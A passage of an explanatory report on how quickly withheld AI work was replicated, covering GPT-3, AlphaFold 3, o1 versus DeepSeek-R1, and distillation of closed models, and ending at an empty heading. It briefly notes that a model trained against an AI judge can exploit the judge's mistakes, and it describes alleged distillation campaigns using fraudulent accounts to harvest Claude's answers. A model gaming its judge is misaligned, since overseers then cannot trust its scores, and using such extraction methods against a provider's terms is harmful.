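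EleutherAI, a volunteer group that Leahy helped found, faced these obstacles without a large company behind it when it tried to replicate GPT-3. Google's free chips had been enough for Leahy's GPT-2 project but not for this one, so the group accepted free compute from a cloud company called CoreWeave. By February 2022 it had trained a model with 20 billion weights, using about a third of GPT-3's compute, but it never produced a full equivalent. Cottier estimates that copying GPT-3's published settings saved the group about a month, while writing its own training code added two months and preparing its own data added another four weeks.

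BLOOM also had important outside help, with French research agencies providing €3 million worth of time on a public supercomputer. Cottier found that the publicity around GPT-3 and free software for training large models, particularly Nvidia's Megatron-LM, had also helped. He was 85% confident that every publicly known model of this kind had come from a company with more than $10 million or from a partnership that included one.

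DeepMind and Google already had the money, engineers and data. Cottier believes they mainly lacked the conviction that very large language models would be so useful, and that GPT-3 convinced them. He estimates that knowing about GPT-3 brought their work forward by six months, with a range of 1 to 18 months. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher at DeepMind, told him that the company had started enlarging its language models before GPT-3 appeared but that the paper gave it an extra push.

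For the strongest rivals, the paper was probably more valuable than the weights would have been. OpenAI seems to have known this, since Cottier estimates that it held the paper back for about four months. DeepMind waited about nine months to publish Gopher. Cottier thinks both delays slowed other developers significantly, though he did not estimate by how much.

### Who could have used the GPT-3 weights

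Cottier used BLOOM, which is about as large as GPT-3, to estimate what a model of that size costs to run. Running BLOOM for a day would cost about $240 and produce 150 million words, which would cost $4,000 from OpenAI's service. Generating as much text as 1% of all posts on Twitter for a year would take about $160,000 of compute and $250,000 of labour. A political organisation or a criminal business could afford that but would struggle to find the millions needed to develop a model.

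For about two years, such a group had to use a service that OpenAI monitored, settle for a weaker model or do without. This restriction lasted much longer than the one on GPT-2. It is hard to say how much harm it prevented, because Cottier measured how the models spread and did not study what people would have done with them.

Reproducing GPT-3 has since become much cheaper. Repeating its training run would take about 215,000 hours on an H100 chip doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and would cost around $590,000 at October 2026 rental prices. Using the smaller model and larger dataset that Cottier calculated would reduce the cost to about $200,000, and later improvements have presumably reduced it further. Hardly anyone has a reason to pay even that, because much stronger models are free to download.

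## AlphaFold 3: a published method rebuilt by outside teams

In May 2024, Google DeepMind published a detailed method for building AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the shapes of biological molecules, and withheld the weights, much as OpenAI had done with GPT-3. Within four months, outsiders had models roughly as accurate as AlphaFold 3. They had needed about two years to match GPT-3 and share the result.

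### What AlphaFold 3 predicts

Many drugs are small molecules that fit into a pocket on a protein and change how it behaves, so chemists want to know the shape the two take together. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, describe a successor that also handles DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules. The team came from DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, a spin-off that develops drugs.

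The user enters the sequence of building blocks in each protein and a line of text that encodes each small molecule. The program looks up similar proteins in public databases, because parts of a protein that change together during evolution are probably close to each other. A large network then estimates how each piece of the complex relates to every other piece. A second network starts with the atoms in random positions and moves them step by step into a plausible structure. It learned this by correcting known structures with randomly displaced atoms.

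One of the tests, PoseBusters, contains 428 structures of proteins with small molecules attached. A prediction succeeds if the small molecule's atoms are typically within 2 ångströms of their true positions (a carbon atom is about 1.5 ångströms across). AlphaFold 3 beat older programs such as Vina by a wide margin, even though those programs start with information from the solved structure. But it sometimes predicted structure in floppy regions that have none, and its antibody predictions kept improving as it made more attempts at each, up to 1,000.

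### A paper without code

The AlphaFold 3 paper came out in *Nature* on 8 May 2024. Its supplement contained pseudocode describing each algorithm in numbered steps, along with network diagrams and training settings. DeepMind did not release working code or weights. It opened a free website for non-commercial use, limited at first to ten predictions a day and a fixed list of small molecules, so a chemist could not test a new drug candidate there.

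Wankowicz, Beltrao and eight other scientists protested in an open letter to *Nature*, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. They wrote that these limits made it impossible to check the paper's main claims, and they expected that turning the pseudocode into a program that came close to the original would take "months of effort". One of them, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for the journal and had repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. More than 650 people had endorsed the letter by 16 May, and more than 1,000 by the end of the month.

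Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) quotes the journal's editor in chief, Magdalena Skipper, as saying that *Nature* sometimes accepts papers without open code and considers "the potential implications for biosecurity" when it does. But GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst* reports that John Jumper, a senior author of the AlphaFold 3 paper, had told the press that DeepMind and Isomorphic consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits far outweighed the small added risk. A *Nature* editorial also argued that journals should work with private companies so that the companies' research is peer reviewed. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University called this a double standard, since the journal expects academics to provide their code.

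Commercial interest explains the decision better than biosecurity does. *Nature*'s news report, quoted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, says DeepMind had presented the website as a balance between research access and protecting commercial interests. Isomorphic was using AlphaFold 3 to develop drugs, so DeepMind had most reason to delay rival drug companies, but the restriction also affected academics.

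Within days of the letter, DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months. Isomorphic Labs dates the release to 11 November 2024, and a short addendum to the paper later that month linked to the code. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but only scientists with an academic affiliation could request the weights. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (November 2026), a study of how AlphaFold 3 behaves on different chips, notes that the weights are still available only from DeepMind. The study's predicted structures also carry a non-commercial licence.

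### Four rebuilds

Several teams had begun rebuilding AlphaFold 3 long before November. Naughton (2024), in *The ABCs of Alphafold 3, Boltz and Chai-1*, compared the resulting programs from the viewpoint of a scientist in industry, who needs to know which ones a company may legally use.

| Model | Team | Released | Accuracy against AlphaFold 3 | Terms at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelixFold3 | PaddleHelix, at the Chinese company Baidu | August 2024 | Comparable on ordinary small molecules, DNA, RNA and proteins, by its developers' account | Non-commercial |
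| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery, an American start-up | 9 September 2024 | 77% against 76% on PoseBusters | Website open to companies; weights non-commercial at first |
| Protenix | ByteDance, the owner of TikTok | November 2024 | Almost identical, in Naughton's reading of the published results | Non-commercial |
| Boltz-1 | PhD students and researchers at MIT | 20 November 2024 | Within the margin of error on most measures, over 541 recent structures | Any use, including commercial |

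The first comparisons were indirect because outside teams could not run AlphaFold 3. Chai Discovery's *Introducing Chai-1* (2024) compared Chai-1's PoseBusters score with AlphaFold 3's. Chai-1 led by one point, or about four of the 428 structures. The MIT team at first tested Boltz-1 only against Chai-1, reasoning in MIT Jameel Clinic's *Introducing Boltz-1* that a model equal to Chai-1 must also equal AlphaFold 3.

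Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared all three models directly in a later version of their paper, *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, and found no clear difference in how well they predicted proteins bound to each other or to small molecules. AlphaFold 3 was slightly more accurate overall, which the MIT team attributed to AlphaFold 3's extra training data on RNA and DNA. Its predictions were also more physically realistic, with about 58% of its top predictions passing every check for problems such as overlapping atoms and impossible bond lengths, compared with 43% for Boltz-1 and 27% for Chai-1. The team then added a step that steers predictions away from impossible shapes, and 97% of predictions from the new version of Boltz-1 passed.

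### How long academics and companies waited

Academics could use DeepMind's website from the first day, within its limits. They could download a comparable model, HelixFold3, after less than four months, and DeepMind's own weights after six. Some research requires the original model. AlQuraishi pointed out that scientists had learned a lot from studying how AlphaFold 2 succeeds and fails, and that they could not do this with AlphaFold 3 until DeepMind released the weights or somebody reproduced the results.

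Companies could use Chai-1 through its website after four months, but Naughton points out that a website is unsuitable for confidential molecules or for more than a few predictions. Serious drug development requires weights that a company can run on its own computers. *Chai-1* (2024), the October preprint, offered the weights for non-commercial use only, but by 30 November Naughton listed them under a licence that allows commercial use. Boltz-1 had appeared ten days earlier. The delay for companies was therefore 5 to 6.5 months.

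Boltz-1 came out nine days after DeepMind gave academics the AlphaFold 3 weights, so companies could download a comparable model almost as soon as academics could download the original. Academics had been able to use HelixFold3 since the end of August, and counting from then, companies waited up to nearly three months longer than academics. Companies still have no general permission to use AlphaFold 3 itself, 30 months after the paper.

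### Why rebuilding was quick

All the data behind AlphaFold 3 was public. Biologists have been depositing structures in the Protein Data Bank for decades, and anyone can download them. The MIT team trained on structures released before 30 September 2021, the same cut-off DeepMind had used. They also reused about 270,000 predicted structures from OpenFold, the open rebuild of AlphaFold 2, so the earlier rebuild made this one easier.

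The training compute was modest too. Naughton estimates that a final training run costs about $100,000, based on the Chai-1 and Protenix papers. This is roughly twice what GPT-2 cost in 2019, and far less than the $1.7 million Meta spent on its final run to copy GPT-3. Boltz-1 needed about a quarter of AlphaFold 3's computing time. It processed 8.7 million training examples in 68,000 steps of 128, while AlphaFold 3 processed about 38 million in nearly 150,000 steps of 256.

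The pseudocode was complete enough for other teams to correct it. Wohlwend and colleagues first reproduced AlphaFold 3 from the supplement and then changed individual algorithms. One algorithm ran two operations side by side, and the team found that the model improved when the second could use the result of the first. They also changed how the program lines up successive versions of a structure, because they had worked out that a model could score perfectly in training and still fail in use. Connor Leahy, by contrast, had to guess at details missing from the GPT-2 paper.

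The MIT group still found the project difficult. Gabriele Corso, one of the lead developers, told Ouyang in *Democratizing science with Boltz-1* that it was far larger than anything the lab had done. Most academic experiments in the field use only a handful of chips, so the group borrowed computing power from the US Department of Energy and a company called Genesis Therapeutics. Jeremy Wohlwend, another developer, said the Protein Data Bank was built for biologists and full of odd cases that took a lot of trial and error to handle. The group could test its changes only on smaller versions of the model, so it could not measure how much each change helped the full-size model.

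Teams working from the same pseudocode and public data took very different amounts of time to rebuild AlphaFold 3. Corso's team spent four months on Boltz-1. AlQuraishi's group, which had made OpenFold, started rebuilding AlphaFold 3 in May 2024. It launched OpenFold3, which companies may use, on 28 October 2025, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*. That was more than 17 months after the AlphaFold 3 paper came out.

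### The open models in 2026

AlphaFold 3 still has a small lead in some areas. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) rates it above the Boltz models at predicting protein structure. But Boltz-2, an open model released in 2025, can also predict how strongly a drug binds to its target, which chemists usually calculate with slow physics simulations. Companies also have more choice, because ByteDance released Protenix-v2 in April 2026 under a licence that allows commercial use.

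Isomorphic Labs stopped publishing its methods. On 10 February 2026 it announced a system called IsoDDE in a 27-page report that gave test results but almost nothing about how the system works. The company says IsoDDE more than doubled AlphaFold 3's success rate on protein–drug and antibody structures, according to an Endpoints News article reposted by Patsnap Synapse. Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI* reports that IsoDDE also beat Boltz-2 at predicting binding strength. AlQuraishi was most impressed by its results on molecules very unlike its training data, but said that "we know nothing of the details".

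It is hard to tell whether anyone has matched IsoDDE in the ten months since, because other teams can compare their scores with those in the report but cannot run the system on new structures. *Beyond AlphaFold 3*, a 2026 comparison of models on antibodies, ran AlphaFold 3, Protenix-v2 and others on the researchers' own machines, but outside researchers cannot run IsoDDE this way. Antibodies are one of the areas where Isomorphic claims its largest gains. The company has also built other versions for its work with drug companies, so a team that matched the published scores might still be behind.

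IsoDDE has probably kept its lead for longer than AlphaFold 3 did. At ten months old, AlphaFold 3 already had at least four close substitutes. But the two cases differ in their data as well as in whether the method was public. IsoDDE's training data includes synthetic structures, and the company also tries to license data from others. If private data accounts for much of the improvement, outsiders could not reproduce it from a published algorithm alone. Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at Takeda Pharmaceuticals, noted that nobody outside knows how much that data contributed. Corso doubts that it was essential, because his team was still making gains with public data. The OpenFold group plans to train on drug companies' private structures, which should help show how much private data matters.

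## OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1: a withheld method found again

When OpenAI introduced o1, a language model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, it published nothing like the numbered pseudocode available to the teams that rebuilt AlphaFold 3. It withheld the model's weights, training method and raw reasoning. A little over four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with similar scores in mathematics, along with its weights and a detailed account of its training.

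### What OpenAI disclosed

Users had known since 2022 that language models do better on hard problems when asked to "think step by step". Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* describes o1 as a specialised extension of that trick. OpenAI published *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) on 12 September, along with an early version of o1 called o1-preview. OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning, but did not give the algorithm, data, model size or compute.

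It did include two graphs of o1's accuracy on the AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students. Accuracy rose steadily with the compute OpenAI used for reinforcement learning and with the compute o1 used to reason before it answered. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-4o, solved an average of 12% of the 2024 problems. The full o1, which OpenAI had not yet released, solved 74% with one attempt at each problem, and 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers.

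OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning. It wanted to monitor the raw reasoning for signs of manipulation without training the model to make that reasoning presentable, but it also cited "competitive advantage" as a reason for hiding it. A rival could have used the raw reasoning as training examples.

The announcement still helped rivals. A laboratory that tries an unproven idea and fails cannot tell whether the idea is wrong or the attempt was poor. After 12 September, every laboratory knew that reinforcement learning on written reasoning could work, that more compute kept improving the results, and roughly what scores to aim for.

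DeepSeek's researchers did not know how OpenAI had trained o1. Their preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists several methods that researchers had tried, including rewarding each step of the reasoning and searching through possible continuations as a chess program does. None had matched o1, and the preprint calls the problem "an open question". DeepSeek tried both methods and abandoned them.

### R1-Zero: training without sample answers

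DeepSeek started with its own base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Developers usually train a base model on sample answers before they begin reinforcement learning. For its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped the sample answers and repeated the following steps thousands of times.

1. The training program gives the model a problem whose answer a computer can check, with an instruction to write out its reasoning first and then the answer.
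2. The model writes a group of different answers to the same problem.
3. The program scores each answer by fixed rules. In mathematics it compares the final result with the known one, and in programming it runs the code against tests. Answers also earn a reward for following the required layout.
4. The program adjusts the weights to make the better answers in the group more likely and the worse ones less likely.

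DeepSeek did not use another neural network as the judge, because the model being trained can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of solving the problems.

The algorithm for the last step is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It compares each answer's reward, r, with the rewards of the whole group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

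Suppose the model writes 16 answers, and each scores 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If four are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so A is about 1.7 for a correct answer and −0.6 for a wrong one. If only one is correct, its A is about 3.9. If all 16 are wrong, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs a base model that already gets some hard problems right by luck.

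GRPO weights each answer's effect on the training by its A. It also limits how far one step can move the model and penalizes drifting too far from an earlier copy. The usual alternative, PPO, trains a second network of about the same size to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer. This is hard for long reasoning, because the model may correct an early mistake much later. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of the work published in *Nature* in September 2025, Guo, Yang and colleagues found that PPO came close to GRPO after careful tuning. GRPO made the training cheaper and simpler, but it was probably not necessary.

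R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, close to the 74.4% that OpenAI had reported for o1. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Words such as "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent until about step 4,000 but frequent after step 8,000. DeepSeek had not given the model any examples of this kind of self-correction. But the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages.

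### From R1-Zero to R1

DeepSeek trained R1, the more polished model, in four stages. It first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples of long reasoning. It then ran the same reinforcement learning as before, with an extra reward for staying in one language. Next, it used the resulting model to produce about 600,000 samples of reasoning, keeping only those with correct answers, added 200,000 samples for other tasks such as writing and translation, and retrained the base model on all of them. A final round of reinforcement learning covered general helpfulness and safety as well as reasoning.

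The table compares R1 with the version of o1 dated 17 December 2024.

| Test | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500, mathematics | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| Codeforces, competitive programming (rating) | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| GPQA Diamond, expert-level science questions | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| Aider, editing code in several languages | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 47.0% | 30.1% |

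R1 matched o1 in mathematics and nearly matched it in competitive programming, but was clearly behind on factual knowledge and code editing. DeepSeek took o1's scores from official reports because the model was hard to access from mainland China, so the two were not tested side by side. R1's base model was trained on web pages up to July 2024, after that year's AIME. DeepSeek had filtered out text that matched the test questions but acknowledged that paraphrases could have slipped through. On the 2025 AIME, a fairer test because it took place after R1's release, R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%.

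### What the training cost

Guo and colleagues put the cost at $294,000, for 147,000 hours on H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. R1-Zero took 101,000 of those hours, or a little over eight days on 512 chips, and the rest went to R1 and its training samples.

The $294,000 excludes salaries, earlier experiments with smaller models on older chips, and the pretraining of the base model, which cost much more. DeepSeek had pretrained that model on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per token for each of the 37 billion weights in use, pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. An H100 doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need 2.3 million hours, which would cost about $4.6 million at the same rental rate. Reinforcement learning and generating samples therefore added only about 6% to the chip time.

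### A gap of 130 days, or less

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that R1 was 130 days behind closed models. He counts from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests to the day the open-weight model's weights became public. For R1, that is from o1-preview on 12 September 2024 to R1's release on 20 January 2025. Raschka puts several other leading open-weight releases two to six months behind, so OpenAI's secrecy about its method did not produce an unusually long delay.

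The interval depends on which model and test one chooses. R1 came out only five weeks after the December version of o1, which it matched in mathematics. But OpenAI had presumably been using o1 internally for some time before September, which would make the true gap longer than 130 days.

Alibaba had also published the weights of a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, before the end of 2024. In DeepSeek's tests it solved 50% of the 2024 AIME, compared with the 45% OpenAI had reported for o1-preview. On the science questions it scored 55%, against 73% for o1-preview. Someone who needed only competition mathematics therefore had an open substitute for o1-preview less than 16 weeks after its release.

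Moonshot, another Chinese company, released a mathematics model called k0-math in November 2024, a visual reasoning model in December and Kimi k1.5 in January, according to the investment news service Longport. Du, Gao and colleagues, who built k1.5, reported that it scored 77.5% on the AIME and said it matched o1. Moonshot had arrived at much the same method as DeepSeek. The newsletter article *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up* explains that Moonshot also trained its model on long reasoning examples before reinforcement learning, then ran a second round to shorten the answers.

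### Whether o1 showed rivals where to look

Three companies catching up within about four months could mean that the idea was already circulating among researchers, or equally that all three learned from o1 which approach to pursue.

Most of the ingredients were public before September 2024. Guo and colleagues cite a 2022 method called STaR, which trains a model on its own reasoning whenever that reasoning leads to the right answer. DeepSeek had introduced GRPO in February 2024 in *DeepSeekMath*, a paper about a much smaller mathematics model. In its introduction to *Teaching LLMs to Reason Better by Thinking Longer*, an interview with o1's developers, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital calls combining language models with the kind of reinforcement learning behind the Go program AlphaGo a "holy grail" for many leading laboratories. Moonshot released its first model so soon after o1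 that the company had probably begun work on it before o1 came out.

DeepSeek may have had the central result before OpenAI announced it. Guo and colleagues report that they applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a model Alibaba released in August 2024, and raised its AIME score to 22.3%. The version Alibaba had trained to follow instructions scored 7.9%. They say this was "prior to the launch" of o1, but the phrase could refer to the experiment or to the release of the base model. If they meant the experiment, DeepSeek must have run it within a few weeks of the model's release. They published this detail a year later, and outsiders cannot check the date.

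There is also good evidence that o1 mattered. DeepSeek's preprint credits it as the first model to improve by reasoning at greater length. DeepSeek had GRPO by February 2024 and, by May, a base model with 230 billion weights, which its later experiments showed was large enough for the method to work. Yet it announced no comparable result until after o1. Its first attempts, with models of 7 billion and 16 billion weights, "consistently failed" to improve much on the AIME. As the answers grew longer, they became repetitive instead of more accurate. A team that did not know the approach could work might reasonably have stopped there.

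DeepSeek has not dated these failures or explained why it persisted. It does report that promising results with a model of about 30 billion weights gave it the confidence to train the full-size one, so its own experiments mattered too. The most likely explanation is that o1 changed how much rivals were willing to spend on the idea more than it changed what they knew. Any estimate of how much time this saved them is a guess, at least as uncertain as Cottier's estimate of how much GPT-3 sped up DeepMind and Google. OpenAI researchers also reportedly suspected DeepSeek of training on their models' outputs, which would have sped up its work in a different way.

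DeepSeek's publication helped a wider group than OpenAI's announcement, which was mostly useful to companies that could afford to search for the method themselves. Anyone with a suitable base model could follow the method DeepSeek published. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) quotes the AI researcher Huan Sun as saying that almost all work that year on reinforcement learning in language models "might have been inspired by R1".

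### Rediscovery that needs a strong model

The timing resembles that of RSA, which GCHQ had kept secret and an MIT team rediscovered within months of Diffie and Hellman's paper. OpenAI's rivals had a stronger hint than the MIT team, because o1 proved that a working method existed.

Testing a guess was much harder for DeepSeek than for the cryptographers. RSA works the same way with tiny primes as with enormous ones, but DeepSeek's method gave misleading results at small scale. With this method, Qwen2-Math-7B scored 22% on the AIME, an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights scored 47%, and DeepSeek-V3-Base scored 71%. The three models differ in more than size, but a researcher who could afford to train only the smallest would have had little reason to expect the method to produce a rival to o1.

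The rediscovery therefore had to come from an organisation with a strong base model and hundreds of chips to spare. A talented student could have found RSA, and Merkle did find part of the broader idea of public-key cryptography as an undergraduate. In 2024 perhaps a few dozen organisations could have trained R1, and OpenAI's secrecy delayed those organisations least.

Most other people had to wait for one of those companies to publish. DeepSeek released R1's weights on the day it announced the model, but its instructions for running the full model call for 16 H800 chips. For people with less hardware, it released six smaller models the same day. It had trained these models, which have between 1.5 billion and 70 billion weights, on R1's answers.

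## Distillation: copying a closed model through its answers

DeepSeek made its six smaller models by distilling R1, which it owned. A company can do much the same with a competitor's closed model if the competitor sells access to it. The company collects enough of the model's answers and trains another model on them. The competitor still has the only copy of its weights, but the new model reproduces part of their capability.

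### Teacher and student

In distillation, one model, called the student, learns from the answers of another, called the teacher. A team asks the teacher many questions and saves the answers, along with any written reasoning the service shows. It then trains the student to predict this text token by token, as a base model learns to predict web pages. Finally, it tests the student on questions left out of the training set to check that the student has learned a skill and not just memorised answers.

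"Distillation" used to have a narrower meaning. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a February 2026 Interconnects essay by Nathan Lambert, who has worked on the open Olmo models, traces that meaning to a 2015 paper in which a student model learned to match all the probabilities a teacher model gave to possible answers. If the teacher gives "Canberra" a 90% chance of being the next word and "Sydney" 8%, the student can learn from the 8% too. Commercial services do not reveal enough of these probabilities, so people who distill models through those services have to train on the text alone.

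A student needs far less data and compute than its teacher did, partly because it starts from a model that somebody has already paid to pretrain. The teacher also provides finished solutions to hard problems, so the student can learn from every token of them instead of having to find correct answers by luck, as R1-Zero did.

### Copies of ChatGPT in 2023

After Alpaca and several similar projects, many people in the industry expected cheap imitation to keep open models level with closed ones. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested that idea. Without using OpenAI's service, the researchers gathered tens of thousands of ChatGPT answers that users had posted online. They trained copies from GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of this material. About 70 crowd workers then blindly compared the copies with ChatGPT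 on 255 new prompts, and rated about 70% of the copies' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

On standard tests, however, the copies were no better than their base models at general knowledge, factual questions or programming, and some got worse as the team trained them on more conversations. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy layout, and the crowd workers often missed their factual errors. When asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, one copy gave an introduction, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but its explanation was completely wrong.

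Copying one narrow skill worked much better. The team had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers like those in a test of facts from Wikipedia. A copy trained only on these quickly approached ChatGPT's accuracy on that test. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that copying ChatGPT broadly would require either a much better base model or an enormous set of answers, closer in size to a pretraining dataset.

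### A thousand worked solutions

By January 2025 researchers had better base models, and some teacher models showed their reasoning. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used both in *s1* to find out how little data a student model needs to become good at competition mathematics. They put 59,029 questions to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which at that time showed users its full reasoning. They removed faulty samples and any question that either of two Alibaba models could already answer, which left 24,496. From these they picked 1,000 across 50 subjects, favouring questions with long reasoning.

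The student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. The team also had a program insert the word "Wait" when the trained student tried to stop reasoning, and the student often went on to find its own mistake. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | AIME 2024, mathematics | MATH-500, mathematics | GPQA Diamond, science |
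|---|---|---|---|
| The student before training | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1-32B, the student after training | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the teacher | 60.0 | Not measured | Not measured |
| OpenAI's o1-preview | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight student of R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

The student solved 17 of the 30 AIME problems, one fewer than its teacher, and 15 without the "Wait" trick. It beat o1-preview in mathematics but remained far behind in science, which depends more on knowledge. Only 53.6% of the 1,000 training solutions were correct, which suggests that the student was mostly learning how to work through a problem at length. Training on 1,000 examples picked at random gave much worse results than training on the chosen 1,000, while using all 59,000 was hardly better. DeepSeek's student, with a stronger teacher and 800,000 samples, did better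 than either.

The training run used about seven chip-hours, or $19 at October 2026 rental prices. R1's reinforcement learning and sample generation took 147,000 chip-hours. The $19 leaves out Alibaba's spending on the base model, the 59,000 answers from Google and the experiments that came first. Distillation lets a team skip those costs or leave them to others. Google soon stopped showing Gemini's full reasoning, and Lambert thinks fear of distillation was the likely reason.

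### What students learn from current models

Experiments confirm that a teacher's reasoning is often much more useful for training than its final answers. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on the output of three commercial models. On school word problems, the student scored 0.8% before training and 3.4% after training on questions and answers alone. When the training data included reasoning, it scored 52% with Gemini 3 Flash Preview as the teacher, 54% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 55% with GPT-5.4 mini. Because the starting score was below 1%, some of the gain may come from learning to present an answer in the form the test expects. On harder competition problems, the student scored 11% after training on answers alone and only 16% with the best teacher's reasoning. Summaries of the reasoning also helped, but less than the full text.

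Hiding the reasoning can even make a student worse. *DistillGuard* (2026) trained a 7-billion-weight Alibaba model on answers with the reasoning removed, and its MATH-500 score fell from 68.4% to 31.4%, presumably because it had learned to answer without working the problem out. Training the original model on full reasoning from a related model twice its size left its score almost unchanged, at 67.8%. A student that is already close to its teacher seems to have little to gain.

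Distillation also transfers skill at operating software. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a student model that completed tasks on websites succeeded 41.5% of the time after training on its teacher's actions and full reasoning, and 33.6% after training on the actions alone. Training on reasoning that was cut off partway gave worse results than training on no reasoning. When the researchers let the teacher think longer, it wrote out less of its reasoning, and the student's success rate fell to 24.4%.

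Students also inherit their teachers' habits, though these may not explain the students' success. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a programming model trained on its work. The student used every type of action its teacher used, but its successful attempts overlapped with the teacher's only slightly more than its failed ones did (20.4% against 19.3%). *Probing to Refine* (2026) found that distilled models are worse than their teachers at handling unfamiliar versions of a problem. For example, a student may solve 5 − 2 = 3 but fail on 3 + 2 = 5.

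### The accusations

Soon after R1 came out, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting o1's hidden reasoning, which DeepSeek denied. According to the Scientific American article on the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, DeepSeek's researchers told reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that its base model's training data included web pages, some of which contained text written by other AI models. In February 2026, Cyber Security News' *Anthropic Claude Under Large Scale Distillation Attacks By Chinese AI Labs* reported that OpenAI had recently warned US lawmakers about DeepSeek again.

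On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and its answer. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it says its terms of service forbid this use. The three companies mostly wanted Claude's skills in reasoning, programming and using software tools. Anthropic caught MiniMax while it was still collecting. When Anthropic released a new model during that time, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

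In June Anthropic told US senators about a larger operation. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had allegedly made nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) had named seven Chinese companies and given much higher figures.

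| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu, also known as Z.ai | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
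| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No figure; it allegedly bought records of other people's exchanges |

Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and had kept the answers for training.

Outsiders cannot check most of this, because only Anthropic has the records. It has a commercial interest in the matter and used the February announcement to argue for tighter controls on chip exports. But it gave specific figures and said other companies had seen some of the same activity on their own services.

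Researchers can look for traces in the finished models instead. The test in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) identified six of seven models distilled from R1 and produced no false positives when R1 was not among the candidates. Over a wider set of teachers, it was right in 63 of 76 cases, but only 46 of 76 when the researchers had tuned it without the teacher in question. At that accuracy, a match would be weak evidence against a particular company.

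Chen and Zhang (2026) gave a Chinese response in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, published in the state-run Global Times. Alibaba had not answered their request for comment. Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, told them that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic agrees that distillation is a normal technique and uses it to make smaller versions of its own models, but objects to the fraud and to competitors copying without permission. Tian's answer does not address the accounts. SenseTime was among the companies Anthropic accused three months later.

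### How much distillation explains

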